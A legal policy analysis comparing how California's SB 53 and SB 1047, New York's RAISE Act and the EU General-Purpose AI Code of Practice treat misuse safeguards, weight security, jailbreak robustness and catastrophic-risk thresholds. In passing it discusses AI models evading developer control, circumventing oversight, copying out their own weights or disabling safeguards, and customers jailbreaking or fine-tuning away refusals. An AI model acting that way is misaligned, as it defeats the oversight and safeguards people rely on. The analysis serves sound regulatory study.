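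Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. This would cover a rule against weapons work in the terms of use, which developers enforce partly by closing accounts. Developers below the revenue threshold must publish this information too. They do not have to write a framework, so this is the closest they come to a required public statement about misuse.

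### Cybersecurity limited to the weights

The July draft's cybersecurity item required the developer to describe both its "cybersecurity practices" and how it secured unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. The draft set no limit on "cybersecurity practices", so the description could have included identity checks on customers or anything else the company regarded as cybersecurity. The enacted item 7 joins the two requirements, so it covers only cybersecurity practices that secure the weights.

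The wording of item 7 removes most of the doubt that "misuse" created in SB 1047's cybersecurity clause. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a nerve agent does not modify or transfer the weights, so item 7 does not cover the refusals that should have stopped the customer.

Item 7 is narrower than the intruder reading of SB 1047, which counted identity checks against banned customers as cybersecurity. A banned customer who returns under a false name gets the model's answers but does not gain access to the weights. Identity checks therefore belong with the other mitigations under item 3, as do access controls that reserve a new model for vetted laboratories. An employee who uses an unreleased model to design malware is also outside item 7 unless they alter or copy the weights, though item 10 covers risks from internal use.

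A filter that screens customers' fine-tuning data is a misuse safeguard that might still count as cybersecurity. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without giving them the weights. A customer could use this service to train away the model's refusals. If the terms of use forbid that, the customer has arguably made an unauthorized modification to unreleased weights. The filter could then fall under item 7 as well as item 3.

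The word "unreleased" could also be read two ways, because a company can release a model to the public without releasing its weights. The better reading is that such weights are still unreleased, since the adjective describes the weights and not the model. Otherwise a developer could omit weight security from its framework as soon as it started selling access to the model. Securing weights against transfer no longer serves a purpose once the company has published them.

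### What happened to the word "misuse"

The July draft required developers to describe how they tested for catastrophic risks, including those from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. The September amendments replaced this with the more general item on thresholds, removing both "malfunctions" and "misuse". Item 10 still mentions a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", so the ten items refer explicitly to models escaping control but not to people misusing them.

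The word "misuse" also does not appear in SB 53's definitions, transparency requirements or incident-reporting rules. The nearest phrase is "malicious uses", in the opening findings. Findings explain why a legislature acted and do not impose duties, although courts can use them to interpret the duties in the law.

SB 53 still covers misuse in substance. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in creating a chemical weapon, and most people who want such help plan to misuse the model, so a developer could not plausibly argue that item 3 is only about malfunctions. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the thresholds item as covering whether risks "arise from misuse or model evasion". The wording closely follows the July analysis and may be left over from it, but it suggests that the committee did not think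 the amendments had removed misuse from the framework.

Industry opposition may have contributed to the change. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in a letter that the bill demanded detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario". The draft required only a description of testing that included misuse, and it let the developer choose the scenarios. The group also objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was not in the 2 September version, so at least part of the letter was probably about an earlier text. No committee analysis connects the complaint with the removal of the word.

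### New York's adoption of the list

Newsom's signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses SB 53's exact definition of a frontier AI framework. Section 1421(1) lists the same ten items in the same order, with only trivial differences in punctuation and form. Misuse safeguards fall under paragraph (c), on mitigations, and the cybersecurity of unreleased weights under paragraph (g).

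New York changed the sentence that introduces the list. California's framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each item, while New York's "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. An approach can be a general policy, such as matching safeguards to the risk. "Handles" suggests what the company does in practice, such as which filters it runs and when it closes an account.

New York's words "in detail" restore some of what California removed from SB 53. The July draft had required a description "in specific detail", and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail. A company operating in both states will probably write one framework, so New York's standard could in practice also determine how much Californians learn about misuse safeguards. But New York does not define "in detail", and it has no equivalent of SB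 1047's requirement that an outsider be able to check whether the developer had followed its protocol.

New York's findings repeat California's concern that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, but omit its reference to malicious uses and malfunctions, along with its examples (hacking, biological attacks and loss of control). As in SB 53, the word "misuse" does not appear in the amended act's definitions, transparency requirements or incident-reporting duties. The omissions from the findings make little difference to what the framework must cover, because New York also copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. However, the act lacks the one phrase in which SB 53 expressly recognises malicious use as a source of such risks.

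### Who decides which safeguards exist

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also addressed misuse safeguards outside the protocol, through a general duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release. SB 53's transparency requirements contain no such duty. New York's amendment repealed the article containing the RAISE Act's duty, and the new transparency requirements do not restore it. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large developer chooses its misuse safeguards and then describes them.

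A company's choice of threshold can decide whether it needs any safeguards. Of two companies with equally capable models, one might set its chemical-weapons threshold at giving useful help to a trained chemist, find that its model crosses it, and add an output filter. The other might set its threshold at guiding a complete beginner through every step, find that its model falls short, and add nothing. Both have set a threshold, tested for it and acted on the result, so both can write something accurate under items 2 and 3.

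A regulator might object that the second company's threshold is too high to meet item 2's requirement to identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The company could reply that the item refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the developer can choose them.

The developer also chooses the headings, because neither law requires the framework to follow the order of the ten items or use their names. Refusal training could go in a chapter on safe deployment or in one on security, beside the protections for the model's weights. Either placement would satisfy the mitigations item if the framework described the training adequately.

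### The case for leaving the choice to developers

This freedom was deliberate. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in July that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

The main argument for this approach is that safeguards change quickly. A law that required a particular kind of filter could force companies to keep using it after someone found a reliable way around it. Newsom made a broader version of this point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and lets them replace a safeguard without waiting for the legislature if they publish the change and the reason for it.

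Supporters also argued that the law builds on what companies already do. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 codified voluntary commitments by developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's letter contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It warned that without such a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This supports making disclosure compulsory, but it does less to show that disclosure is enough, because a company under pressure to cut back could weaken its framework and publish a justification.

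At the September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked whether people with bad intentions would care about following the law. Wiener replied that developers can design models to "reduce the ability of people to use them for terrible purposes". His answer shows that he expected misuse safeguards to provide much of the protection against such people, even though the bill let companies choose the safeguards.

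### The missing minimum

Critics can point out that neither law sets a minimum for those safeguards. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office promised "commonsense guardrails", but the statute does not specify whether a model must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The committee wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and "whether", taken literally, would allow a company to explain that it does nothing to manage them.

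A document with no measures to reduce risk probably would not meet the definition of a framework, which calls for protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks. This implies that a developer needs some mitigation, but not that the mitigation must work well or address misuse in particular.

The July draft would have made weak safeguards easier to spot. It required developers to state what they would do when a model reached each threshold, and how they assessed how well their mitigations worked. A company might have had to commit in advance to adding a filter if its model passed a certain chemistry test. Under the enacted text, it can instead describe a process for choosing mitigations later. Third-party assessment remains as item 5, but a company could apparently satisfy it by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

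Defenders of the law can reply that publicity will partly substitute for a minimum standard. The Working Group report predicted a "race to the top", in which companies improve their practices because everyone can see who falls behind. In the example of the two companies, outside experts could read the second company's threshold and criticise it as too high. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that experts could themselves test models against the published thresholds.

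But the report predicted that this race would follow when companies' claims were both disclosed and verified. The September amendments removed the audits that would have checked whether developers followed their protocols. The committee had argued for those audits by comparing self-assessment to students grading their own exams. Developers can also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Some redactions are sensible, since a full description of a filter would help people evade it, but they make comparison harder.

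A minimum could also develop through item 1. If standards bodies or the industry agree on how well a model should resist jailbreaks, developers will have to describe their approach to incorporating that standard. They would not have to adopt it, but publishing an explanation for ignoring a widely accepted standard could embarrass them.

Flexibility is a good reason not to write particular filters into a statute, but it is a weaker objection to SB 1047, which did not do that. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. They could have changed their methods as often as they liked, and a court could still have decided that the result was inadequate. The better argument against such a duty is that a developer could not know in advance what a court would find appropriate. Hochul raised a similar objection when she said that the first RAISE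 Act lacked "adequate specificity". A published framework gives the developer more certainty because the developer writes the commitments itself, but a cautious company can get the same certainty by promising less.

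## Safety mitigations and security mitigations in the EU Code

Under the EU Code, as under SB 53, each company writes its own risk plan. Unlike the American texts, the Code divides the measures in that plan into "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations". Its examples of safety mitigations include filters, refusal training and staged access, while its security mitigations mostly protect the model's weights. Companies that sign the Code also commit to mitigations that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, a minimum standard that SB 53 lacks.

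### One framework and one model report

The Safety and Security chapter, one of three in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, has ten commitments, each with detailed, numbered measures. In Commitment 1, signatories commit to adopting a single Safety and Security Framework (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). The framework must describe at a high level how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets this as a description of how the company will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, which the Code's glossary supports, the framework has to cover both safety and security mitigations.

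The company also defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and outlines in its framework the safety and security mitigations it would need at each one. For example, one tier might be the ability to give a trained chemist real help with a nerve agent. At that tier, a company might plan to add an output filter and guard the model's weights more closely. SB 53's July draft similarly linked thresholds to planned responses, but the enacted law dropped that link.

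If the company finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must add safety mitigations, security mitigations or both, and reassess the risks before proceeding. At this stage it can use either type of measure, as long as the measure works.

Whether a mitigation is classed as safety or security matters more in the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe all its safety mitigations, how they meet the Code's standard, and their limitations. A company that knows its refusal training fails against a certain style of prompt should therefore tell the AI Office. For security, the company must describe its goal, its mitigations and how they meet the goal, and justify any departure from the Code's own list, but the measure doesn't require it to describe limitations.

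Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. The measure does not list an equivalent description of security mitigations, but a more general duty to keep track of mitigation decisions covers both.

### The safety mitigations in Commitment 5

Commitment 5 has a single measure, which requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. It lists eight examples of safety mitigations, none of which contains the word "misuse". The table shows which are misuse safeguards.

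| Example in Measure 5.1 | Is it a misuse safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Sometimes. Leaving out papers on nerve agents would be one, but the Code's own example concerns models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests | Yes, if the requests are harmful |
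| Staging access to the model | Yes |
| Offering tools that help others reduce the risks | It depends on the tool. A filter for companies that build products on the model would be one |
| Techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour | It depends on the behaviour |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as ways to identify a model | Partly. They could help trace an agent that someone uses for crime, but also prevent accidents between agents |
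| Emerging mitigations, such as ways to see into a model's reasoning | Mostly not. The examples concern models that hide their reasoning or subvert their own safeguards |

The entry on staged access covers limiting a model to vetted users, widening access gradually as the company monitors what happens, and initially withholding the weights from public download. These are only examples, and although account bans are not among them, bans follow naturally from the monitoring described. Another part of the Code suggests that companies collect information about breaches of a model's use restrictions, and closing the account is an obvious response to a serious breach.

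None of the eight examples is compulsory. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a company could in principle do without refusal training if other measures kept the risk acceptable. But a company that relied on refusals would have to show that they hold up well enough against people who try to get past them, whereas under SB 53 it might be able to just describe them.

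How robust safety mitigations must be depends partly on how the company releases the model. A company that sells access through its own servers can back up weak refusals with an output filter. A company that publishes the weights can't rely on refusals or output filters, so it might have to remove dangerous material from the training data or delay publication.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires model evaluations to assess how well safety mitigations work, including against jailbreaks, to the extent that the company relies on them to judge the risk acceptable. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the "misuse actors" in the company's risk scenarios. For instance, if a scenario involves criminals who can fine-tune a model, testing it only by typing questions into a chat window is not enough.

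Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers still partly define compliance by their own criteria, and that nobody compels them to disclose decisions about what "safe" means or when to stop testing as choices. The first claim is accurate for the risk tiers, which each company sets for itself. The second is less accurate for signatories, who must justify their criteria for acceptable risk in the framework and explain in each model report how they decided to proceed. The AI Office can at least see that a company set its chemical-weapons tier unusually high, and ask why.

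### The security mitigations in Commitment 6

Under Commitment 6, signatories agree to adequate cybersecurity for their models and the physical infrastructure that houses them. This security must keep risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable.

Each company starts by writing a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include what the Code calls non-state external threats, which are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such attackers have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

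The goal must also cover insider threats, which the Code defines broadly enough to include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, accidental leaks, and an AI model that copies out its own weights. The Code covers hostile states only as "other expected threat actors", so the company has some room to decide whether it expects them. But it must consider its models' current and expected capabilities, and the developer of a model that excels at cyberattacks would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service would want it.

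Appendix 4 of the Code lists the measures that signatories use to meet the goal.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Danger | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Network break-ins, phishing and malware | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Copying or reading of the weights in storage, transit or use | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
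| Interfaces | Theft through software that has access to the weights | Checks at least every six months on which people and programs have access, limits on the rate of output |
| Insider threats | Employees, infiltrators and the model itself | Background checks, isolated environments ("sandboxes") for running models |
| Assurance | Weaknesses that the company has missed | Independent reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws |

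None of these measures would have stopped the nerve-agent customer, who had permission to use the chatbot and never touched the weights.

The list in Appendix 4 is also stricter than the one in Measure 5.1. A signatory must implement the security measures in the appendix or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and must explain any substitution to the AI Office. Measure 5.1 only gives examples of safety mitigations. A company therefore has to justify an alternative if it stops encrypting its stored weights, but if it stops filtering outputs, it only has to show that its remaining safety mitigations are appropriate. This may be because cybersecurity has well-established methods, while nobody yet knows which misuse safeguards will last.

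Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, because a better one is available for free. Commitment 5 has no such exemption. Because refusal training is a safety mitigation, a company needs it wherever the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, even in a model that Commitment 6 exempts. If refusal training counted as a security mitigation, the company could drop it from those models.

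The security commitment ends once the company makes the model's weights available for download, but the safety commitment covers the model's entire life. A company that plans to publish its weights therefore has even more reason to build safeguards into the model itself.

### The legal basis in Article 55(1)

Article 55(1) of the AI Act, in the copy published as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

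- (a) evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- (b) "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks"
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them
- (d) ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

Samwald and colleagues give a legal reference under each commitment. The reference for Commitment 1, on the framework, is "Articles 55(1) and 56(5), and recitals 110, 114, and 115 AI Act". For Commitment 5 it is "Article 55(1) and recital 114 AI Act", and for Commitment 6 it is "Article 55(1), and recitals 114 and 115 AI Act".

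These references do not identify which of the four duties each commitment fulfils, but the wording makes it fairly clear. Commitment 6 repeats point (d)'s phrase "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and its reference to physical infrastructure. Commitment 5 is about keeping systemic risks acceptable, which is the subject of point (b). The European Commission's *Recital 114*, which appears under both commitments, also separates the aim of "identifying and mitigating those risks" from that of adequate cybersecurity.

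Recital 115, the only reference that Commitment 6 has and Commitment 5 lacks, complicates the division. Recitals, like the findings in SB 53, guide interpretation but create no duties. According to the text in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, cybersecurity protection against "malicious use or attacks" should take account of:

- accidental model leakage
- unauthorised releases
- circumvention of safety measures
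- cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft

Jailbreaking circumvents safety measures, and the nerve-agent customer intended malicious use. The recital therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of cybersecurity, much as SB 1047 does if "misuse" there includes misuse by customers.

Samwald and colleagues departed from the recital by placing circumvention of safety measures under safety mitigations, which the Code requires to withstand jailbreaking. The recital's other items stay under security. Commitment 6 names unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft in almost the recital's words, the glossary covers accidental leakage as a form of insider threat, and much of Appendix 4 is about cyberattacks.

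This makes little practical difference to a signatory, because following the Code means meeting both commitments. It could matter more to a non-signatory, which has to show in some other way that it fulfils each duty in Article 55(1). If such a company described only encryption and background checks under point (d), the AI Office could cite the recital and ask what the company does about jailbreaks. The company could point to its work under point (b), so the recital is more likely to affect how the company organises its evidence than which safeguards it needs.

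### Measures that could fall on either side

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows how to resolve doubts about the Code's wording. It interprets another part of the Code, Commitment 8, on who inside a company manages systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and finally the provision's purpose. The Code's own interpretation clause favours readings that serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

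**Protection against jailbreaks** is a safety matter under the Code. Measure 5.1 specifically mentions jailbreaking. Recital 115 of the Act hints at the opposite, but a specific provision in the Code is better evidence of the Code's categories than a general recital in the Act. The list of risk sources in Appendix 1 supports the same division, with separate entries for "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model.

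**Identity checks on customers** mostly belong under safety as well, because the Code gives "limiting API access to vetted users" as an example of staged access. (An API lets other programs use the model.) Appendix 4 also calls for strong "identity and access management", but this concerns staff logins, since its purpose is to prevent unauthorised access to the company's network.

An identity check meant to stop banned customers from returning under false names is harder to classify. It is better read as a safety mitigation, because the appendix's objectives concern networks, weights, interfaces and insiders, and it has nothing on screening customers. But Commitment 6 covers "unauthorised access" without specifying access to what, and a banned customer who returns is using the model without permission. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the check could therefore be a security mitigation,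 and a company that described it under both headings would not be wrong.

**Defences against extraction through a public interface** are both safety and security mitigations. An attacker may be able to work out part of a model's weights by sending it very many queries and analysing the answers. To prevent this, Appendix 4 calls for companies to harden any interface that has access to the weights, "using methods such as output rate limiting". A cap on how much text each account can draw from the model is therefore a security mitigation. It also slows down a customer producing thousands of phishing emails, so it is a misuse safeguard under Commitment 5 as well.

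Distillation is harder to classify because it copies much of a model's behaviour but none of its weights. The phrase "model theft" in Commitment 6 is broad enough to cover this, but the matching objective in the appendix is to prevent exfiltration of the parameters (the Code's word for weights). A company could reasonably argue that the appendix does not require defences aimed only at distillation.

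**Insider threats** come under security when the insider is trying to steal the model's weights. An employee who uses an internal model to design malware has authorised access and copies nothing, but might still fit the glossary's definition of insider threats, which is "hostile operations" by people with access to sensitive resources. Apart from background checks, though, the security measures in the appendix would do little to prevent this misuse. Monitoring what employees ask the model would do more, and that is a safety mitigation. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, applies before release as well as after it, so it covers models that only employees can use.

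The Code's definition of insiders also includes AI models, so measures against models that escape human control are split between security and safety mitigations. A sandbox that stops a model from copying its own weights is a security mitigation, while preventing the same model from disabling its other safeguards is a safety mitigation. The classification depends mainly on whether a measure protects the model from being taken or tampered with, or limits what the model does, rather than on whether the threat is a human attacker or a malfunctioning machine.

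The same activity can be a safety or a security mitigation, depending on its purpose. Companies may search their training data for material that would give the model undesirable tendencies, which Measure 5.1 lists as a safety mitigation. Appendix 4 calls for them to check the data for signs of tampering, a security mitigation meant to reduce the risk of sabotage.

### What changed after the third draft

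The division between safety and security predates the final Code. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and the second followed on 19 December. The third appeared on 11 March 2025 with 16 commitments on safety and security, compared with ten in the final text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports around 1,000 participants in the drafting process. One working group, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was responsible for technical mitigations for both safety and security.

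The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered safety mitigations in Commitment II.6 and security mitigations in Commitment II.7. It already counted filters and refusal training as safety mitigations. The draft differs from the final Code mainly in the standards that each type of mitigation had to meet.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
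|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Split between the rules on deciding whether to proceed and the list of safety mitigations | In the list of safety mitigations |
| Standard for safety mitigations | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks |
| Standard for security mitigations | At least RAND's SL3 security goal | A Security Goal that the company defines, covering at least non-state attackers and insiders |
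| Specific security measures | Illustrative examples | Default measures, which a company may replace with equivalents |
| Models weaker than a downloadable one | No exemption from the security commitment | Exempt from the security commitment |
| Information other than weights | Security commitment also covers training data, training code and algorithmic insights | Not named in the security commitment |

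SL3 comes from a scale of security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. The third draft tied it to "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", and required companies to work towards the next level, SL4, if they foresaw more capable attackers. The final Code contains neither requirement and mentions RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance.

This loosened the security requirements less than it might seem, because the glossary's definition of non-state attackers still sets a fairly specific minimum. Companies also lost some freedom, since the listed measures became the default. Removing the SL4 requirement probably matters more. A company that foresees attacks by a hostile state must now include that state in its Security Goal, but the Code no longer names a level of protection it has to reach.

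The final Code's measures on safety mitigations address misuse more clearly than the third draft's, which did not mention jailbreaking. Under that draft, a company could have argued that its refusals were state-of-the-art even if they were easy to bypass, because its competitors' were too. Under the final wording, being no worse than competitors is not enough if a safeguard fails against attacks the company should expect.

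Under both the third draft and the final Code, companies describe their safety and security mitigations in the framework. The third draft also included an optional outline that put both in one chapter called "Technical systemic risk mitigations". The final Code has no outline, but a company can still organise its framework that way.

### Who signed, and what adherence proves

By April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it probably has no practical effect yet for most of these signatories. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, was still not on the list.

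xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It therefore has to show that it complies with the AI Act's transparency and copyright obligations by "alternative adequate means". For the subject of misuse safeguards, however, xAI has made the same commitments as the companies that signed everything.

A company could sign and follow the Code and still, in principle, fall short of Article 55(1) of the Act. The Code's first objective is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence". The third draft contained almost the same caveat. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have nevertheless confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

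Article 55(2) of the AI Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office can accept that evidence or find it insufficient.

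The distinction became more important on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). A signatory whose refusal training had failed could cite its framework and model report in reply, but the AI Office could still conclude that the training was not robust enough.

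## Which misuse is covered and which must be reported

The American texts cover only misuse that could contribute to a disaster, and they define disaster differently. The largest difference is that SB 53 covers a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself but not one that helps a person carry it out, whereas the EU Code covers both. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require large developers to plan for misuse that they don't have to report until it has caused a catastrophe.

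### How large the harm must be

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act address "critical harm", SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act address "catastrophic risk", and the EU Code addresses "systemic risk". The table shows how each term applies to the two kinds of misuse that legislators discussed most.

| Text | Size of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
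| SB 1047 | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | Creating or using a weapon | The model attacks critical infrastructure or gives "precise instructions" for doing so |
| First RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Creating or using a weapon | Not named, but included if the model commits a crime with "no meaningful human intervention" |
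| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Expert-level assistance | The model conducts an attack or assists in one |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Expert-level assistance | The model attacks with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
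| EU Code | No fixed number | Enabling attacks or accidents | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |

SB 1047 does not define "mass casualties". Its weapons clause also applies only to mass casualties, so it would not have covered a radioactive device that contaminated a port and cost billions but hurt few people. Another clause, on "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, could still have covered such an attack. The later American texts have no such clause.

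The September 2025 amendments broadened SB 53 in only a few places, including the threshold of 50 people, which the July draft had set at 100. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener at a hearing where that number came from. Wiener's communications director later told the newspaper that they "had to pick a number."

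Another change narrowed the law. The July draft, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law keeps only "single incident". This matters particularly for misuse, because a criminal who finds a method that works will usually repeat it. Suppose a gang sends AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to break into 200 hospitals, one after another, and does $10 million of damage at each. Under the July draft, the $2 billion total would have passed the $1 billion threshold as one scheme. Under the enacted law, a developer could argue that these were 200 incidents, each far below the threshold. SB 1047 avoided this problem for attacks on critical infrastructure by referring to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

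SB 53 counts damage to both tangible and intangible property, so stolen money or destroyed data could count towards its $1 billion threshold. A fall in a company's share price could not, because the law excludes lost equity value.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has no casualty or damage threshold. It quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale.

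The Code applies that definition to the best-known dangers by listing four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: the kinds of weapons in the table, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

### Helping a chemist and helping a hacker

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the customer's nerve-agent plans even though the customer makes every decision. The definition requires only that the model provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of the weapon and that the potential harm be large enough.

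The clause on cyberattacks, by contrast, covers a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that either is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A hacker who asks a chatbot for malware, tests it, asks for corrections and then launches the attack has supervised every step, so the model has assisted in the attack, perhaps decisively, but has not conducted it unsupervised. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety, summarises this part of the definition as "Autonomous cyberattack".

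The July draft did not have this gap, because its list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September amendments moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed assistance from the cyberattack entry. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes made to address opposition, but gave no separate reason for removing assistance.

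The committee's defence of the new definition does not quite match the definition's wording. The committee justified listing cyberattacks by saying that a frontier model can write the code for a virus and can also find exploitable weaknesses autonomously. But writing the code for someone else is assistance, which the amended clause no longer covers. SB 53's findings also give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example of catastrophic risk, without requiring the model to act alone.

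How much misuse the clause still covers depends on the word "meaningful", which the law does not define. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank, and the agent does so unsupervised. The better reading is that the clause covers this attack, because "conduct" means the attack itself, which nobody supervised. One could instead call the criminal's instruction a meaningful human intervention, which would take the attack outside the clause. But then the clause would cover little more than attacks that nobody asked for, and many of those already fall under the separate entry for models that evade their developer's or user's control. The better reading does have an odd result, since SB 53 would cover the attack if the agent carried it out alone but not if the criminal directed it throughout.

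There is a case for treating hacking and weapons differently. Security professionals write attack code every day to test their own systems, and their requests can look much like a criminal's, while very few people have a good reason to ask for a nerve-agent recipe. But this difference is a reason to design hacking safeguards carefully, and SB 53 only requires companies to describe their approach to those safeguards.

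The gap may also be smaller in practice. A model that can run a large cyberattack alone can almost certainly help a person run one, so a company that tests for the first ability will also learn a lot about the second. The safeguards for the two cases differ more than the tests do. An output filter that blocks malware mainly protects against people who are directing an attack themselves, and a developer could leave that use of the filter out of its frontier AI framework.

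SB 1047 treated hacking more like weapons, since "precise instructions" for an attack were enough, but the attack had to be on critical infrastructure, defined by its importance to California. The first RAISE Act does not mention cyberattacks. One of its two routes to critical harm is through the kinds of weapon in the table. The other is through a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would amount to aiding and abetting such a crime. This second route does not cover a model that helps a hacker who types the requests, even if the help would amount to aiding and abetting, because the hacker is intervening.

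In the amended act, the New York State Senate (2026) copied California's clause, including its treatment of cyberattacks.

The EU Code's entry on cyber offence applies whether or not a person directs the attack. It covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Its examples include automated discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them. A company that signs the Code must therefore assess how much its model helps human hackers, even if its California framework omits this.

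The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations and has no counterpart in the American definitions. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, drawing on a list of examples that includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A company could still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of either kind.

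### Information that is already public

Legislators did not want to hold AI developers responsible for repeating dangerous information, such as chemistry, that is already available in a library. The Assembly committee traced SB 53's approach to the Working Group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what search engines and other older technologies already make possible.

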